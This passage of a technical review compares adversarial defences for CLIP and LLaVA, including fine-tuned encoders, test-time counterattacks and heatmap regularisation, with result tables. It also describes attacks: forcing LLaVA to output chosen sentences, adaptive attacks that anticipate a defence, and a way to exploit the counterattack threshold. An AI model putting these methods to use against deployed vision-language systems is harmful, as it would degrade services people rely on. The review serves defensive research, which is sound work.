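PGD finds a perturbation δ that makes a wrong class description score higher than the correct one, and training then adjusts the image encoder f so that the correct one scores highest again. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of these defences, ordinary adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the alignment between images and texts. TeCoA preserves that alignment, but only for the class names in its training set.

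*Robust CLIP* describes two problems with TeCoA training. Image vectors can shift badly relative to texts that training never used. Their lengths can also change arbitrarily, because the cosine ignores length, and this harms models such as LLaVA that use the vectors without normalising them. After TeCoA training on ImageNet at 2/255, accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures rose from 74.9% to 80.2%, but average accuracy over 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%.

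FARE, the method that *Robust CLIP* proposes, uses no texts or labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder and minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|f(x+\delta)-f_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2^2.$$

When the loss is low, the new encoder gives both the clean and the attacked picture nearly the same vector that the original CLIP gave the clean one. This preserves the vector's length as well as its direction, so LLaVA can use the new encoder without retraining. In the same test, FARE averaged 67.0% over the 13 datasets.

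The drawback is that FARE penalises every movement of the vector equally, whether or not it would change a label. On ImageNet pictures attacked at 2/255, FARE was right 46.1% of the time and TeCoA 62.3%. On the other datasets they had about the same accuracy, at 43.1% and 43.6%.

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replace the squared distance with a cosine. If u is the clean picture's vector and u′ the attacked picture's, both from the encoder in training, the loss is

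$$-\tfrac12\big[\cos(u',\,\mathrm{sg}(u)) + \cos(u,\,\mathrm{sg}(u'))\big].$$

The symbol sg, for stop-gradient, means the program treats a vector as a constant. Hossain and Imteaj include it because an encoder could also minimise a cosine loss by giving every picture the same vector. As printed, the stop-gradient doesn't prevent this. Both vectors come from the same weights, so the gradients of the loss's two halves add up to exactly half the gradient of the plain cosine loss. The encoder more likely avoids collapse because training starts from CLIP and lasts only two epochs at a low learning rate.

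Hossain and Imteaj also object that squared distance favours pixel-level similarity, but FARE applies it to vectors, and for vectors of length 1 it equals 2 − 2cos. Unlike FARE, Sim-CLIP ignores length and has no frozen copy to hold the clean vectors in place. It aligns the two views with each other, so both could drift away from the original.

Most newer methods add further constraints to keep the model close to the original. PMG-AFT trains the model to classify attacked images and to match the original model's predictions. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the original text encoder's local responses to limit how far the image vector drifts. Zhang, Huang and colleagues keep TeCoA's approach but replace its fixed template with richer descriptions.

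None of these methods protects against changes to the text. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder to resist such changes, but does so separately from the image encoder. It leaves open whether an attacker could still succeed by changing the image and text together, as Co-Attack does.

### How well the fine-tuned encoders hold up

*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports results under ten-step PGD for Pets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. The table compares these results with those in *Robust CLIP*, which used two stronger attacks of 100 steps each. Each cell gives accuracy on clean pictures, then on attacked ones.

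| Test | Attack budget | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 1/255 | 87.4% / 1.0% | 62.1% / 38.4% | 79.4% / 31.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, ViT-B/32 | 4/255 | 87.4% / 0.0% | 53.9% / 3.7% | 70.1% / 0.3% |
| *Robust CLIP*, ViT-L/14 | 4/255 | 93.2% / 0.0% | 76.1% / 55.2% | 87.1% / 50.7% |

At the same budget, FARE's attacked accuracy is 0.3% in one paper and 50.7% in the other. The encoder that scored 50.7% is larger and was trained on ImageNet with ten attack steps per picture, while the other was trained on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. Zhu and colleagues' figures match, after rounding, those published earlier in 2025 in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe), so their results don't independently confirm each other. Papers on test-time defences often use the smaller models trained on TinyImageNet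 as baselines, which makes fine-tuning look weaker than it can be.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested captioning in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They put several encoders into LLaVA and attacked the whole model with APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. Their stronger attack tries several reference captions, then attacks again the pictures on which it has not yet succeeded. The CIDEr scores below are for 500 MSCOCO pictures.

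| Encoder | Clean | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Stronger attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| FARE | 108.7 | 67.2 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| Sim-CLIP | 106.8 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 15.0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 120.3 | 102.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |

Hossain and Imteaj had found the opposite order at 4/255, with 90.3 for Sim-CLIP and 83.5 for FARE. The retest used encoders retrained for larger pictures, which may explain part of the difference. But *Robust CLIP* reports only 40.9 for FARE at 4/255, using a pipeline of attacks like the one in the last column. A captioning score under attack therefore means little without a description of how thorough the attack was.

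AdvXLCLIP-L is a CLIP-style encoder that saw adversarial images throughout its original training on web-scale images and text. Malik and colleagues conclude that staying close to CLIP's original vectors limits how robust FARE and Sim-CLIP can become. That is plausible, but AdvXLCLIP-L also had far more adversarial training, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

They also tried adversarial training on LLaVA while keeping the ordinary CLIP encoder. The average clean captioning score over two datasets fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the stronger attack was zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised the score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5. The language model apparently can't make up for an encoder whose vectors an attacker can move freely.

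### Defences that leave the encoder alone

A test-time defence processes each picture as it arrives. The simplest kind averages the predictions for several transformed copies of it. Xing and colleagues used nine copies, made with flips and crops. A perturbation often fails on a copy that has moved, as happened when Athalye's first guacamole picture was rotated.

Their own method, the test-time counterattack (TTC), attacks the incoming picture again. It first adds weak random noise n and measures how far the image vector drifts:

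$$d(x) = \frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}.$$

An attacked picture's vector drifts unusually little under weak noise, which Xing and colleagues call false stability. If the drift, d, is below 0.2, the defence takes a few PGD steps to push the vector as far as possible from its original position. These steps maximise the label-free distance described earlier, but measured from the incoming picture instead of the clean one.

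*ATAC* objects that moving away from a wrong vector doesn't necessarily lead towards the right one. The counterattack often works anyway, probably because adversarial perturbations are fragile. In tests at 4/255 on eight datasets, *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) added random noise of up to 48 levels to every picture, and accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 0.01% to 60.5%.

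They also found that false stability reverses under stronger noise, when attacked pictures drift more than clean ones. They use this larger drift to decide when to counterattack. Replacing TTC's original threshold with theirs raised accuracy on clean pictures from 61.7% to 73.2% and barely changed it on attacked ones, from 69.7% to 69.6%.

The threshold matters because a counterattack can make the model misclassify a clean picture. When the researchers applied TTC to every picture, accuracy was 70.9% on attacked pictures but only 21.3% on clean ones. This suggests that an attacker could exploit the defence by changing only the drift, and not the label, so that the counterattack spoils the picture.

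Zhu and colleagues' method, COLA, compares five versions of the picture with 50 descriptions of each class, written by a language model. It projects the image vectors onto the space that the text vectors span, and chooses the class whose descriptions match the set of versions at the lowest total cost. The projection probably contributes little. If Π is the projection and a text vector t already lies in that space, then

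$$\cos(\Pi u,\,t) = \frac{u^{\top}\Pi t}{\|\Pi u\|} = \frac{u^{\top}t}{\|\Pi u\|}.$$

The denominator is the same for every class, so the projection can change which class scores highest only if the text vectors lie partly outside the space or the method combines several versions of the picture. In Zhu and colleagues' own comparison, the projection added little more than three points, while the whole method raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures from 1.1% to 50.0%.

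These are the Pets results for the three defences, again with clean accuracy first. The encoder is the same ViT-B/32, without fine-tuning.

| Defence | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed copies | 88.1% / 50.3% | 88.1% / 3.2% |
| TTC | 83.4% / 57.9% | 64.7% / 24.6% |
| COLA | 87.9% / 77.2% | 87.9% / 29.2% |

### Does the attacker know about the defence?

These figures look much better than those for TeCoA and FARE, but they come from an easier test. The attacker computes the perturbation on the defended model when the defence is a fine-tuned encoder, but on plain CLIP when the defence is applied at test time, so the perturbation isn't designed to survive the defender's processing.

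FARE also does very well against an attacker who knows only plain CLIP. *Robust CLIP* tested LLaVA with the FARE encoder on MSCOCO pictures attacked at 4/255 through LLaVA's original encoder. The captions scored 105.3, about the same as on clean pictures (102.4).

| Test-time defence | What the attacker knew in the tests |
|---|---|
| TTC | CLIP's weights, but not the counterattack |
| COLA | CLIP's weights; the paper reports no attack designed against COLA |
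| *FPT-Noise* (2025), which adds noise fitted to each picture | CLIP's weights, but not the defence |
| Counterattack triggered by strong-noise drift | CLIP's weights, but not the defence |
| Random noise before LLaVA | In one test, that the defender adds noise |

Xing and colleagues do describe how an informed attacker could proceed, although they report no results. The attacker includes the defence in the loss and approximates the counterattack by a single step:

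$$\varphi(x') \approx x' + n + \eta\,\nabla_{n}\|f(x'+n)-f(x')\|.$$

The attacker then runs PGD on the classification loss of $\varphi(x')$ instead of $x'$. The formula contains a gradient, so this attack needs second derivatives, which makes it slower but still possible. An attack on a gradient heatmap needs them for the same reason. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that attacks of this kind have broken test-time defences for ordinary classifiers.

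The noise defence for LLaVA had the most informative test. Malik and colleagues let the attacker average the loss over many noisy copies, and the noise still brought caption quality close to that of robust models. They say it does not protect against fully adaptive attackers with white-box access. Random noise may therefore help against someone who prepares pictures for a public CLIP model without knowing how they will be processed, but the evidence doesn't support relying on any of these defences against an attacker who has studied it.

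### Defences for heatmaps

Averaging a gradient heatmap over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, gives the gradient of a blurred version of the score. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the change that moved all the importance from one pixel to the other in the two-pixel network only reduces the first pixel's share from 53% to 47%. But averaging also makes the heatmap less faithful, as Tan and Tian proved.

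The guarantee is also weak for large pictures. If the gradient's length never exceeds G and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged gradient $\bar g$ satisfies

$$\|\bar g(x+\delta)-\bar g(x)\|_2 \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

A change of 8/255 to all 150,528 colour values has a Euclidean length of 12.2. With σ = 0.15, the bound on the difference is about 65G. Two vectors no longer than G differ by at most 2G anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing here. Averaging may still help in practice, but an attacker who knows about it can average over noisy copies too.

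Computing the heatmap with smoother softplus activations lowers the network's curvature, which limits how fast the gradient can change direction. This largely undid the attacks in Dombrowski and colleagues' test. However, the new heatmap describes the smoothed network, while the original network still makes the prediction.

To protect a patch-text map, the patch vectors must be insensitive to small pixel changes. Controlling curvature does not ensure this, because a perturbation $\delta$ changes the similarity $s_p$ of patch $p$ by $\delta^{\top}\nabla_x s_p$ to first order. An encoder with no curvature would have perfectly stable gradient heatmaps, but an attacker could still change its patch-text map.

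**Attribution regularisation.** Developers can also penalise changes in the heatmap during training. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*, saw that attacks on CLIP's label often move its patch-text map to the background or another object. They fine-tune the encoder with

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\|A(x')-A_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2 + \beta\,\|A(x)-A_{\text{orig}}(x)\|_2,$$

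where x′ is the attacked picture, A is the map for the correct label and $A_{\text{orig}}$ is the original CLIP's map. The first penalty keeps the attacked picture's map near the original clean one, and the second does the same for the clean picture's map.

Across 16 datasets, average accuracy under 100-step PGD was 29.5% with cross-entropy alone. Adding the penalty that stabilises attacked maps raised it to 31.7%, and then adding the penalty that preserves clean maps raised it to 42.0%, so most of the gain came from the second penalty. Under AutoAttack at 1/255, the method reached 30.9%, almost the same as PMG-AFT's 30.8%, and the researchers had changed β for that test. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that the settings Yu and colleagues chose for TinyImageNet give worse results when the model is trained on ImageNet.

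The main experiments measure accuracy rather than how much an attacker can still change the heatmap. The maps used as training targets are also questionable, since Li, Wang and colleagues found that CLIP's original patch-text maps tend to highlight the background. Training an encoder to reproduce a misleading map makes the map more stable without making it more informative.

Feng, Wu and colleagues (AAAI 2026) add a similar penalty to prompt tuning, which usually freezes CLIP's weights and learns a few input vectors, such as replacements for the words "a photo of a", from a small number of examples. They combine attention with gradients to make heatmaps for both the picture and the text, and training keeps these heatmaps consistent between clean and attacked pictures.

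They report a better balance of clean and attacked accuracy than earlier methods on 11 datasets. This is evidence that the penalty helps protect the label, but not that the map would resist an attack aimed at the map itself. And if the learned vectors are only on the text side, an attacked picture's patch vectors move exactly as far as before.

A defender can compute heatmaps with two methods and raise an alarm when they disagree. This works against an attacker who targets only one method, since ADV² perturbations often failed to transfer between methods. But an attacker who knows both can add a second term to the loss to target the other method too. For CLIP, the methods often disagree even on clean pictures. The original patch-text map and the corrected one can be nearly opposite, so a strict threshold would cause constant false alarms.

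### Does a robust encoder have a stable patch-text map?

A stable image vector doesn't guarantee stable patch vectors. Suppose the image vector were the average of two patch vectors, with similarities of 0.30 and 0.10 to "cat". If an attacker could swap the two, the average and its similarity to every text would stay the same, but the heatmap would reverse.

In CLIP, the connection is even weaker because the final patch vectors don't contribute to the image vector. TeCoA's loss uses only the image vector. *Robust CLIP* computes FARE's loss from the class token alone, so it doesn't directly penalise changes in the patch vectors.

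Some benefit is still plausible because the class token and the patches pass through the same layers, so an encoder that damps a perturbation early protects both. LLaVA provides indirect evidence, since it reads the vectors of all the tokens from CLIP's second-to-last layer. At a budget of 4/255, all 150 attempts to force a chosen sentence succeeded with the original encoder, while none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at that budget, even with 10,000 steps each. Including every token in FARE's loss brought no further improvement in early experiments.

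Malik and colleagues come closer to a direct measurement in their study of LLaVA. They compared the visual features of clean and attacked pictures, taken after the small network that passes them to the language model. The average cosine similarity was 0.53 with CLIP and about 0.95 with AdvXLCLIP-L after adversarial training of LLaVA. These features come from CLIP's patches, but the attack targeted the caption, and they compared the features outside the space where CLIP compares patches with texts.

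*Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports a related result for DINOv2, an image encoder that learns without text. An attack on its features ruined both classification and segmentation, which labels each part of a picture. A few extra trained tokens undid most of the damage, but the attacker in that test didn't know about them.

Even a cosine of 0.95 would allow an attack. Two vectors of length 1 with that cosine are 0.32 apart, so a patch's similarity to a text could change by as much as 0.32. Similarities across a patch-text map may differ by far less.

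No published study appears to have tried an attack that moves the heatmap, such as X-Shift, on an encoder trained with TeCoA, FARE or Sim-CLIP. *Robust CLIP* lists explainability among the effects it did not examine. The experiment would take little effort because the encoders are public.
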